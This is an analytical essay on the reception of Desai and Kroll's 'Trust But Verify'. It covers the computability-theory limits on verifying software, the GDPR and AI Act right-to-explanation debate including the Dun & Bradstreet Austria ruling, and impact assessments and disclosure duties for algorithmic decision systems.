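# The reception of Desai and Kroll's "Trust But Verify" and its critique of algorithmic transparency

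## What Desai and Kroll argued, and what computability theory supports

"Trust But Verify: A Guide to Algorithms and the Law" is a 2017 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology by Deven Desai, a law professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist. It concerns the software that governments and companies use to decide, for example, who gets a loan, whose tax return to audit and which travellers to pull aside. Many legal scholars had proposed to control such software through algorithmic transparency, meaning disclosure of how a system works, such as its source code, data or decision rules. Desai and Kroll replied that disclosure cannot guarantee that anyone will find a system's misbehaviour, partly for mathematical reasons. They instead proposed technical accountability, which means building software so that it produces evidence others can use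 to check that it followed the required rules. Desai and Kroll disclosed a gift from Google, where Desai had previously held a post.

Their target was a line of legal writing about the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs outsiders may see but whose workings they cannot. Danielle Citron had described in 2008 how automated benefits systems made systematic errors out of public view. Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) gave the complaint its popular name, and in a joint article of 2014 the two wrote that "transparency of scoring systems is essential". (The same article also asked that regulators be able to test scoring systems, so disclosure was never the whole of what they wanted.)

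*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), which Kroll wrote with Huey and five others from computer science, law and policy, laid much of the groundwork for the reply. In it, they argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair, mostly for reasons that do not depend on a theorem. Lay people cannot read code, and experts misjudge it. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that endangered most internet users, remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and the best commercial bug-finding tools missed it. In machine learning, a program derives its decision rule from data, so the source code shows the learning method but not the rule. Publishing a rule also does not show whether the agency used it. For example, a traveller selected for a "random" search cannot learn from the code whether an official re-ran the draw until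 her name came up.

These observations concern reviewers and institutions, and they are hard to dispute. Heartbleed counts against the idea that open code gets examined, but it is only weak evidence against disclosure itself, since people did eventually find the flaw. Desai and Kroll adopted this material and gave the mathematical part more prominence.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

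Computability theory studies which questions a computer can answer at all, however much time and memory it has. A question is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. The best-known case is Alan Turing's halting problem from the 1930s, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run forever.

Running a program is not a reliable way to find out whether it will ever stop. If it stops, the answer is yes, but a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

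Turing proved his result by contradiction. If some program H could always determine correctly whether any given program would finish on any given input, one could use it to write a second program, D. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to check whether P would finish when given its own text as input. D then does the reverse, looping forever if H outputs "finishes" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

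In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to program behaviour in general. He proved that for any nontrivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether the program has it. Rice's theorem applies only to behaviour, so it covers whether a program treats men and women alike, but not whether the program's text contains the word "gender", which a simple search can determine.

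Suppose a lender's software approves everyone who earns more than $30,000, and a programmer then changes how it treats applicants from one group. For them, the software first runs an unrelated program, A, and rejects the applicant if A finishes. Everyone else still gets the ordinary rule. The software therefore rejects members of that group because of their membership only if A finishes. A perfect discrimination checker would have to answer correctly for any A, so it could also determine, for every program, whether it halts, which Turing proved no program can do.

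One might object that if A never finishes, the group's applicants wait forever, which is also discrimination. The example avoids this problem if the software numbers the applications and runs A for at most as many steps as each application's number. The software rejects an applicant from the group if A finishes within that limit, and applies the ordinary rule in all other cases. This version always gives an answer. If A would finish at step 5,000, the software rejects every applicant from the group from application 5,000 onward. If A never finishes, it always treats the two groups alike. To determine whether the software discriminates, the checker therefore still has to know whether A halts.

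Desai and Kroll claimed only that no method works for all programs. They accepted that analysts can establish a great deal about many programs, especially those designed for such analysis. Desai made the same point under the heading "Not a Free Pass" in his slides *Algorithms and the Law* (2016 or later), writing that a general "transparency tool" may not exist but that computer science has rich means of reducing the problem. Kroll and colleagues had likewise written that testing can establish specific facts about restricted classes of programs.

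The theorem still leaves two broad ways to verify software. It rules out a checker that answers every case correctly, but not one that is right whenever it answers and otherwise reports "don't know". A regulator could then admit only software that the checker clears. Some harmless programs would fail, and their makers would have to rewrite them in a plainer form. Aviation partly follows this approach. As Kroll and colleagues describe, engineers use restricted languages and analysis techniques to make sure that guidance software never crashes. The second way is to require the builder to supply a proof that the program obeys a rule. Finding such a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but checking it is mechanical, since a machine only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. Technical accountability relies on this difference to move the hard work to the party who knows the system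 best and can still change it.

### Finite models and the cost of checking

A credit model in daily use is far more restricted than an arbitrary program. Once trained and frozen, it performs a fixed list of arithmetic operations and stops, and its application form allows a finite number of possible answers. In principle, an examiner could run it on every possible application and record every decision, and neither Turing's proof nor Rice's theorem rules this out. The repaired lending example worked only because application numbers had no upper limit. If they were capped at a million, the checker would only need to run A for a million steps to know everything relevant.

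A cap can remove what makes a program interesting to a mathematician. The programming newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. With a limit on the search, the program always halts, but it tests the conjecture only up to that limit. A regulator loses nothing from a cap, because the capped program is the one that decides the loans.

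The same reasoning applies to every physical computer. A machine with finite memory has finitely many internal states, and if it takes no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever. In theory, an observer could therefore always determine whether the machine halts by waiting for it to stop or repeat a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power 8,192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, so the wait could be too long to be practical.

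If a model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^30 possible applications, or about 1.07 billion. A million tests cover about 0.09% of them. An outsider who submits one application a second to the lender's website needs 34 years to try them all, while an examiner who has a copy of the model and can run a million cases a second needs 18 minutes. This difference is an argument for disclosure, at least to an examiner, and it is hard to reconcile with the more sweeping statements that disclosure is futile. But exhaustive testing quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With sixty, the same examiner needs about 36,500 years.

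Testing every input is the least efficient approach, though. Kroll and colleagues note that if an analyst can show from the code that a program behaves identically across a class of inputs, one test covers the class. A simple points-based scorecard with sixty inputs needs no enumeration, because a reader can see the weight on each input. For models that are harder to read, the examiner can take two copies of the model, set the group field differently in each, and ask whether any otherwise identical application makes their decisions differ. This is a satisfiability problem, which is decidable. No known method solves every case quickly, but existing software handles many large cases well.

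For the systems that most worry lawyers, "undecidable" should therefore usually read "expensive, sometimes prohibitively so". The difference matters in practice because money, access and simpler design can all make an expensive analysis more feasible, whereas no amount of money can get around Turing's proof. *Accountable Algorithms* blurs the two. In a footnote, Kroll and colleagues argue that full test coverage must be too expensive, since modern software would otherwise have no bugs. They then cite Rice's paper as the formal version of this argument, although that paper concerns undecidability rather than expense. They also call any analysis of an existing program "inherently and fundamentally incomplete", which is true of a method meant for all programs, but many individual programs can be analysed completely.

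Later writers have stretched the point further. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues wrote that determining what an algorithm will do by reading its code is "a mathematical impossibility", and concluded that one must run it. Their footnote cites a textbook on computation and, for the legal setting, Desai and Kroll. A direct citation like this is stronger evidence of the article's influence than a shared argument, where a later work makes the same point without citing the article. Such a work may have taken the point from *Accountable Algorithms*, which appeared in the same year and shares an author with the article, or from any computer science course.

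The passage overstates the theorem. People read short programs correctly every day, and running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tried. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues drew an optimistic conclusion from it. They distinguish the "trainer", the algorithm that learns from past data, from the "screener", the scoring rule it produces. An investigator can ask which outcome the trainer had to predict and which data it received. The investigator can also change one feature of an applicant to see whether the screener's decision changes, an experiment nobody can run on a human manager. They therefore argue that discrimination should become easier to prove, provided that the law makes firms store every component, including the training data, and let others examine and experiment with it. They cite Desai and Kroll on the limits of reading code, but they also call for a good deal of disclosure.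 The two positions are compatible because records that others can test are a form of checkable evidence. However, a reader who knew "Trust But Verify" only through this footnote might think Desai and Kroll considered code review worthless.

### The specification problem

Desai and Kroll also argued that a rule must be precise before anyone can check software against it. This argument does not depend on Turing's work. Engineers express precise rules as invariants, which are facts about a program that hold for every input. A program's specification is the full set of invariants it should satisfy. "Never approve a loan above $50,000" is an invariant, but "Do not discriminate" cannot be one until it is defined more precisely.

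Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, that 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay, and that its model predicts repayment perfectly without using the group field. The lender approves 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second. A check for use of the group field finds none, and a check of error rates finds zero in both groups, but a check of approval rates finds a disparity of 50% against 20%. All three results are correct, and which check should decide whether the model is acceptable is a legal question. Even the most obvious choice, requiring the model to ignore the protected trait, can produce unfair results. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college whose applicants submit recommendation letters from racially biased teachers. Only a model that uses race can learn that students from one group go on to earn better grades than their letters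 would predict, and correct for it.

As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, legislators often leave such choices open on purpose, because vague wording lets opposing sides agree on a text. Software needs precise rules, so a programmer ends up making the choice, perhaps without noticing.

This is the stronger half of the case against relying on disclosure, since it applies equally to a model with three inputs and one with three thousand. It is also a problem for Desai and Kroll's own proposal, because evidence of compliance is worth little until someone has decided what compliance means. Kroll and colleagues grant that showing a procedure is consistent does not show that the policy is good. Disclosure has an advantage here, because citizens can read a rule and object to it before anyone has agreed on a formal test for it.

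### Is any software inherently inscrutable?

A company could easily use these mathematical limits as an excuse, arguing that nobody can blame the operator for a system that cannot be fully understood. Kroll (2018) disputed this excuse in *The fallacy of inscrutability*. He conceded that fundamental mathematical limits can make some software difficult or impossible to examine, but added that designers can avoid those limits by building systems that support examination. In his view, a system that nobody can examine is therefore the result of someone's choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and he would call it malpractice to deploy technology that is inadequate to its task.

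He distinguished two ways of understanding a system. Intensional understanding comes from knowing its design, including what its makers wanted and which alternatives they rejected and why. Extensional understanding comes from measuring its inputs, outputs and effects on people. He argued that operators always have some of both, because they have decided that the system is fit for use and must have had reasons. He attributed the black box that outsiders face to the operator's power over them, not to the machine's complexity.

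The argument relies partly on changing what counts as understanding. Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, though the company knows that the system raises clicks and revenue. A regulator could demand that knowledge, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know why she saw a particular advertisement.

The 2018 paper fits the 2017 article more closely than its title suggests. Both rest on the premise that a reviewer who arrives after the fact with only the code may learn little, and in both the conclusion is that the duty falls on the designer. In 2017 Kroll and Desai were answering people who expected too much from disclosure, while in 2018 Kroll was answering people, including technologists, who had given up on understanding. He also asked for more disclosure than many transparency advocates had.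 He wrote that demands for transparency must cover the whole design process, including who set the requirements and how anyone knows that the finished system meets them.

### The remedies

Desai and Kroll scaled their remedies to the power of whoever runs the software. They set the strictest requirements for government, because its decisions can deprive people of liberty or benefits and the people affected cannot switch to another provider. *Accountable Algorithms* suggests what such requirements could contain. Kroll and colleagues wanted an agency to be able to show that it applied the same rule in every case, that it fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect, that anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision, and that no interested party controlled any random draw. Their worked example was the American diversity visa lottery, which allocates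 a limited number of visas by chance. Cryptographic methods would let the State Department prove much of this while keeping applicants' data private.

Desai and Kroll proposed that companies in regulated industries give their regulator evidence that their software meets the sector's rules. Companies would not have to publish their code, which would protect trade secrets and make the system harder to game. In other industries, Desai and Kroll relied mainly on evidence that companies provide voluntarily, reasoning that firms benefit from being able to prove their good conduct, with legal protection for whistleblowers as a backstop. They considered outside audits useful but incomplete.

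The voluntary tier is the weakest, and computability theory does not strengthen it. The theorems explain why evidence from a system's builder is worth more than an outsider's inspection, but they don't give a firm that profits from a doubtful practice any reason to produce that evidence.

Desai and Kroll also acknowledged that their tools suit software that stays the same between testing and decision, while some machine-learning systems keep adjusting their rules as new data arrive. If an examiner spends 18 minutes trying all 1.07 billion applications, the model may have changed by the time she finishes. An agency that records its rule in advance has to record a new one after every update and show that the update was legitimate. In 2017 they had no general solution for such systems.

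## Legal texts and rulings on the right to explanation

Desai and Kroll wanted companies in regulated industries to show regulators that their software follows the rules. European law also gives rights to the people such software makes decisions about. When the article appeared in 2017, legal scholars disagreed about whether European law included a right to explanation, meaning a person's right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that it does.

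### The wording of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation among these safeguards.

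Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require an organisation to notify people about automated decision-making when it acquires their data, and Article 15 lets people request the same information later. In each case the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and expected consequences for the person. The word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

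### The dispute among scholars

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman claimed in a short 2016 workshop paper that the GDPR creates a right to explanation, and the press repeated the claim. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied that the regulation creates only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. A notice given in advance can cover only the general workings, since a lender can describe the kinds of data its model uses but cannot give reasons for a decision it has not made. Wachter and colleagues read Article 15 as equally limited, partly because of how courts and national laws had treated a similar right in the EU's 1995 data protection directive. An earlier draft of the GDPR had contained a right to have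 specific decisions explained, and they inferred that legislators had dropped it on purpose. They warned that the law could prove "toothless" and proposed amendments.

Their distinction matters less for simple models, as Wachter and colleagues partly concede. Suppose a scorecard gives 2 points for each year at the same address and 10 for a permanent job, and the lender approves anyone with at least 20. An applicant with six years at her address and a temporary job can work out that she has 12 points and that a permanent job would have brought her to 22. She can understand the decision from the general description of the scorecard. With a complex model, she would learn very little from a list of the data it uses.

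Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought both sides had neglected the most relevant words in the text. They argued that information about the logic has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed judging the information by what it enables her to do, such as contest the decision. At a minimum, she should understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They left the form of the explanation open so that the law would not rule out complex models that someone can usefully explain in another way.

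Selbst and Powles also set technical feasibility aside, writing that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, nobody can use it without changing or violating the law. Desai and Kroll had started from what computer science can establish and asked lawyers to design rules around it. Kroll later took a view closer to Selbst and Powles's position, that deploying inadequate technology amounts to malpractice.

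Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, accepted that the GDPR offers something like a right to explanation but considered it a poor remedy. They found the law restrictive and unclear about when the right applies. They also doubted that computer scientists' explanations would provide the "meaningful information" the law requires, since their usefulness depends on the type of explanation, the number of variables and the person asking. They saw more promise in explanations that explore how a model behaves around one person's case, and in methods that learn a model's behaviour from outside, because these methods raise fewer worries about trade secrets. They worried more about a "transparency fallacy", and thought other parts of the GDPR could help, including rights to erase and transfer data, privacy by design, certification and impact assessments.

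Desai and Kroll cited Edwards and Veale's paper, posted in May 2017, for its doubts about explanations, so on this point "Trust But Verify" drew on the European debate as well as contributing to it. Desai and Kroll added that an explanation can make a wrong answer more credible and does not prove that the system operated correctly.

A true explanation can mislead in this way too. Suppose a lender requires an income of €3,000 a month from residents of one district and €2,000 from everyone else. It rejects a resident who earns €2,500 and tells her that she would have got the loan with €3,000. This is correct, but it sounds like an ordinary income rule, so she has no reason to suspect that her address mattered unless the lender tells her or she can compare her result with those of applicants from other districts.

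### Similar doubts in later work

Several later authors also concluded that explanations are not enough. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) pointed out that people may be able to read a model's rules without knowing whether the rules are reasonable. For example, a model might give lower scores to loan applicants who fill in forms late at night because such applicants have repaid less often in the past. This explanation is easy to follow, but it doesn't settle whether a lender should use the pattern. Selbst and Barocas called explanations "necessary but not sufficient" and wanted developers to document how they built a model, including the options they rejected.

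Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, argued that an institution should have to justify its choices to someone with the power to sanction it. They preferred a regulator with enough information and resources to an isolated individual, who has little of either. The GDPR gives regulators considerable power, including fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, expected these powers to matter more than the wording of Articles 13 to 15. He considered the right to explanation "unambiguous" when read with the regulators' own guidance, though it might not require a complete explanation for each individual. He thought the right's real force came from combining it with audits and with duties to build data protection into a system's design, and he expected this combination to become the standard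 for companies using machine learning. His approach is close to Desai and Kroll's proposal, but he relied on legal compulsion, whereas they relied on companies' self-interest for much of the private sector.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, criticized the techniques themselves more harshly, calling explainable AI "fool's gold." They distinguished it from interpretable AI, which can be useful where appropriate but may be less accurate, and they wanted policymakers to face that trade-off openly.

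These works share arguments with Desai and Kroll, but some of their citations are to other works. Selbst and Barocas cite *Accountable Algorithms* in their introduction for the concern that automated decisions escape accountability, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also cites it when introducing the problem of black-box decisions. Gillis and Simons cite Edwards and Veale when they warn that technical explanations can distract from the more important parts of the GDPR. At least two other sources therefore raised the same doubts, and Desai and Kroll had used one of them.

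### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided what the disputed phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information, the company went to court and claimed a trade secret. It had told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, nevertheless concluded that the company had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more.

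CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the information the company had given her showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to determine what information she needed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her verify all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court feared that without a means of checking, any company could supply incorrect information.

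The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Its main reason was that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the grounds for it. This is essentially Selbst and Powles's test, and the Court used the non-binding Recital 71 to support it. The Court rejected the claim of Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR does not require explanations of specific decisions. But it agreed with them that the required information has limits, since a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

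They had also worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, because few people could use the right if trivial human involvement were enough to avoid the rule. The Court had already ruled out one way of avoiding it in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone.

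The 2025 ruling best fits Desai and Kroll where the Court of Justice held that a company does not satisfy its duty to explain by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. Desai and Kroll had likewise argued that giving people the code is not enough for them to understand the system. The Court added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it, a position Kroll had taken in 2018.

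The Court also suggested that a credit-scoring decision might be adequately explained by telling the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This takes much less work than proving that a model never discriminates. For a model with thirty yes-or-no inputs, changing each of the applicant's answers in turn takes 30 runs, and changing every pair takes another 435. Testing every combination of answers would take about 1.07 billion. The mathematical limits that Desai and Kroll emphasised concern a program's behaviour on all inputs, so they hardly affect an explanation of one decision. The ruling therefore describes a workable individual right that Desai and Kroll did not foresee, and which requires neither published code nor an applicant who can read it.

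Such an explanation is also more precise than many that the critics had in mind, because the company reruns the actual model instead of approximating it. To do so, the company needs the version that made the decision. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the Court's ruling, and a company that updates its model every month would have replaced it about sixty times in that time. Desai and Kroll's demand for records that others can check is therefore useful to individuals as well as regulators.

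The ruling is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must allow a person to determine that the decision was based on it. The Court of Justice replied that a company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the score it gave CK and the actual assessment. A false explanation is therefore unlawful, but the Court did not say that CK must receive the means to detect one. It did not adopt the expert's list of other people's scores, which is the kind of evidence that could expose a hidden rule about one district. On this point Desai and Kroll's objection still stands. Yet Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was useful even though it was wrong, because its mismatch with the outcome gave CK and the Vienna court something specific to challenge.

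Companies cannot avoid the duty to explain by claiming a trade secret. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Desai and Kroll also wanted to protect secrets by sending evidence to a regulator instead of the public. The European procedure goes further, because the authority or court may give the individual some or all of the information. But a confidential review does not by itself show that the documents a company hands over describe the rule it used. A company would be better able to prove this if it had recorded the rule in advance, in a form it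 could not later alter.

The Court left the outcome of CK's case to the judges in Vienna because it only interprets EU law in such proceedings, as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states. CK had already won a final judgment in 2019, so the right is workable in principle but has been slow to enforce.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act has since added a second right. Douglas (2025) reports in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR and AI Act* that a person can obtain from the organisation using a system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers cases that the GDPR excludes because they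 are not based "solely" on automated processing. But an organisation might give both explanations without showing how the model treated the person's data.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 uses the same high-risk category but is separate from those duties, in the remedies section of a chapter on monitoring and market surveillance. The postponement alone therefore does not determine when people can use the right to explanation.

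Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, doubts that either law can protect people when the model is complex. Common techniques for explaining such models, including LIME and Shapley values, estimate which inputs mattered without showing how the model actually reached its result. He warns that these estimates may be inaccurate and may create misplaced trust, a concern close to Desai and Kroll's own. He proposes limiting fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret, and never automating predictions of human conduct, such as whether someone will default on a loan. His warning applies less to the explanation that the Court suggested in CK's case, because a company can rerun even a very complex model with one answer changed. That would show an applicant what would have changed her result, but not whether the lender had a good reason for the rule.

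## Disclosure duties, impact assessments and whistleblowers

A right to explanation helps one person understand one decision. Other proposals would open whole systems to scrutiny by requiring agencies to publish their code or study a system's likely harms before buying it, or by protecting insiders who report wrongdoing.

### Publishing source code

Desai and Kroll mentioned a New York legislator's call for software transparency. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the New York City Council, introduced a bill that would have required city agencies to publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. Agencies would also have had to run the software on data that the public submitted and return the results. Desai and Kroll's objection applies mainly to the source code requirement. The testing requirement would have let people see how the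 software treated cases they chose, without having to read any code.

The Council dropped both requirements, so the city never learned what publishing the code would have revealed. It instead passed a law creating a task force to recommend rules. The task force reported in November 2019 and gave general advice, such as setting up a central structure to oversee the city's systems. Some members had complained that the city would not tell them which systems it used.

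Courts have sometimes forced companies to hand over code, with better results than one might expect from Desai and Kroll's argument. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the law professor Sonia Katyal describes a New Jersey case in which a court ordered the developer of a breathalyzer's software to disclose it. The software's detection of catastrophic errors was switched off, so it could appear to run correctly while executing invalid code. Katyal also describes an error in STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence. The error was in a conditional command, so it affected few cases and even the developer had trouble detecting it. She argues that nobody would have found it if the code had stayed secret.

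Tests can easily miss a fault like the one in STRmix. If a faulty command affects one case in 100,000, a thousand random tests have only about a 1% chance of triggering it, while a careful reader of the code may spot it. This is a reason to keep code review available, especially in criminal cases, where a defendant has a strong motive to pay for it. It doesn't refute Desai and Kroll, who denied only that disclosure guarantees that faults will be found.

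Code is less informative when a program learns its rule from data. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, Yoo (2024) argues that developers should also disclose information about their training data and pre-release tests, and that someone should keep evaluating the system after release. His examples include Zillow, a property company that lost billions of dollars on a business that used algorithms to buy houses. Some observers blame the pandemic, which made the housing market behave differently than it had before. A reviewer could have read every line of the code beforehand without finding that problem. When Yoo discusses code disclosure, he cites *Accountable Algorithms* but not "Trust But Verify", so the two papers only share an argument here.

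### How an impact assessment works

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of a system's likely harms, usually carried out by its developer or user before deployment. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), Reisman, Schultz and colleagues designed one for public agencies. They wrote for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that had called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited "black box" systems.

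In their proposal, the process starts before the agency commits to a system. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system" and tells the public what each system is for, whom it will affect and when it will start. It then assesses the system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plans how outside researchers can examine it. The public can comment on all of this. If the agency conceals a system or fails to address a serious concern, people can go to an oversight body or a court. The agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

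The scope of an assessment duty depends on how it defines the systems it covers. Reisman and colleagues don't want agencies to assess a spell-checker, but a definition limited to software that profiles individuals would leave out policing tools that predict crime by location. They also want the duty to apply however an agency acquires a system. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. After journalists reported on the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let it expire.

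Impact assessments and technical accountability both create evidence in advance, but for different questions. Suppose a city wants software to select benefit claims for fraud investigation, and its rule gives extra weight to claims from poor districts. A technical check could confirm that the software applied this rule to every claim and that nobody had altered it. An impact assessment would examine whether the city should single out poor districts at all, and the software could pass the technical check even if the city should not.

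The two methods work better together. Desai and Kroll's approach needs someone to state precisely what the software must do, and an assessment with public comment is a reasonable place to decide that. But an assessment describes the system only as it was when the agency studied it. Reisman and colleagues would accept a minimal renewal when nothing significant has changed, and outsiders need a reliable record of the software's versions to check that.

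Christian Sandvig, who studies how to audit algorithms, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he does not see impact assessment as mainly a transparency measure, although it may require some transparency. In the testimony, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he also doubted that assessments would catch enough. Many scandals involved results that no one would have wanted, and he worried that developers could not have foreseen some of them however carefully they thought about the system. Technical accountability has the same weakness, because engineers can check for a harm only after someone has thought to specify it.

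There is little sign that Desai and Kroll shaped these proposals. AI Now adapted the model of environmental impact statements, which American agencies have written since a 1970 law required them. Reisman and colleagues list the research on algorithmic accountability that they draw on, including work by Edwards and Veale and by Selbst and Powles, but not by Desai and Kroll. Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) cites other works when it introduces the problem of overseeing opaque AI.

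### Compliance in practice

Selbst identifies two aims for impact assessments by private companies. One is to make developers consider social harms early, while changes are still easy to make. The other is to document their decisions and reasons, so that others can hold them to account and policymakers can learn from them. Both aims depend on cooperation from the regulated companies, since only they have the necessary information. He expects the profit motive and fear of liability to frustrate the first aim in the short term. The second is more robust because policymakers can learn from the records even if some companies don't comply fully.

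A company or agency can also comply fully and still measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) studied the history of impact assessments in other fields and warn that organisations may define "impacts" as metrics that are convenient for them but distant from the harms people experience. For example, an agency might report that new software changed the average care budget by only 1%, although it had cut some disabled people's budgets in half and raised many others slightly. Partly for this reason, Metcalf and colleagues want affected communities to take part in the assessment.

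Canada's federal government already requires departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment for automated decision systems. Selbst notes some doubt about how often they do so, citing a 2021 *Globe and Mail* report in which the privacy commissioner said the defence department had skirted federal rules when using AI. A Seattle law requires city agencies to disclose their surveillance technology and report on its effects, but according to Reisman and colleagues, by March 2018 the city had begun to publish a list of its technologies and had not started the reports on those already in use. They still considered the list valuable because it let the public ask informed questions.

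These cases support Desai and Kroll's doubts about relying on disclosure, but they also count against any scheme that depends on the organisation under scrutiny to produce the evidence. A department that doesn't fill in a questionnaire is unlikely to build software that proves its own compliance unless someone forces it to.

### The case for public access

In *Access to Algorithms*, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba (2020) gives the fullest defence of disclosure for government systems. She cites Desai and Kroll as scholars who consider disclosure insufficient. She argues that the debate has neglected existing law, especially the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and its state equivalents.

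One of her main examples is a 2015 lawsuit in West Virginia by people with severe intellectual and developmental disabilities. Medicaid, the state's health insurance programme for poor people, paid for care that let them live at home. A contractor, APS Healthcare, interviewed them every year and used a secret algorithm to set their budgets. In 2014 the budget of one plaintiff, Tara R., fell from about $130,000 to about $72,000, and she had to move from her family home to an emergency care facility and then a group home. The plaintiffs' conditions were stable, and APS did not explain the cuts. When they appealed, APS replied that it could not exceed the "algorithm-generated budget", and administrative judges deferred to the algorithm.

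In 2016 a federal court ordered West Virginia to stop using the algorithm. The state had not revealed which factors the algorithm used or how it weighted them, so the plaintiffs could not meaningfully challenge their budgets. The state replaced the algorithm with tables that set a budget from a person's living situation and answers to specific assessment questions, and it promised to make the tables public.

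The obstacle here was a contractor's secret formula, so undecidability was irrelevant. Once the state publishes such a table, a recipient can look up her own answers and calculate her budget. If the result differs from the state's figure, she has evidence of an error without needing an expert or a cryptographic proof. Disclosing a simple rule can therefore provide the kind of verification that Desai and Kroll wanted. Bloch-Wehba says her article does not settle how transparency law should deal with machine learning, where Desai and Kroll's objections are stronger.

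She also argues that the public has its own interest in examining algorithms, separate from the interest of the people affected. Courts in criminal cases sometimes let a defendant examine an algorithm while keeping it from everyone else. She thinks this overlooks the public's role in monitoring government. A right of access that anyone can use also shifts some of the burden from poor litigants to journalists and campaigners.

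In the Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, she uses this argument against expert oversight. She criticises *Accountable Algorithms* for treating accountability as proof that a system followed its rules, an approach that leaves developers much discretion and does not address how the public could take part. The criticism also applies to much of "Trust But Verify".

Desai and Kroll have a good reply, though, because they rejected disclosure only as a sufficient remedy and wanted the strictest requirements for government. They could agree that citizens should see and debate the rule, and add that citizens also need evidence that the agency used it. For example, even if West Virginia published its tables, Tara R. could not tell whether an official had entered her answers correctly unless she could also see the entries.

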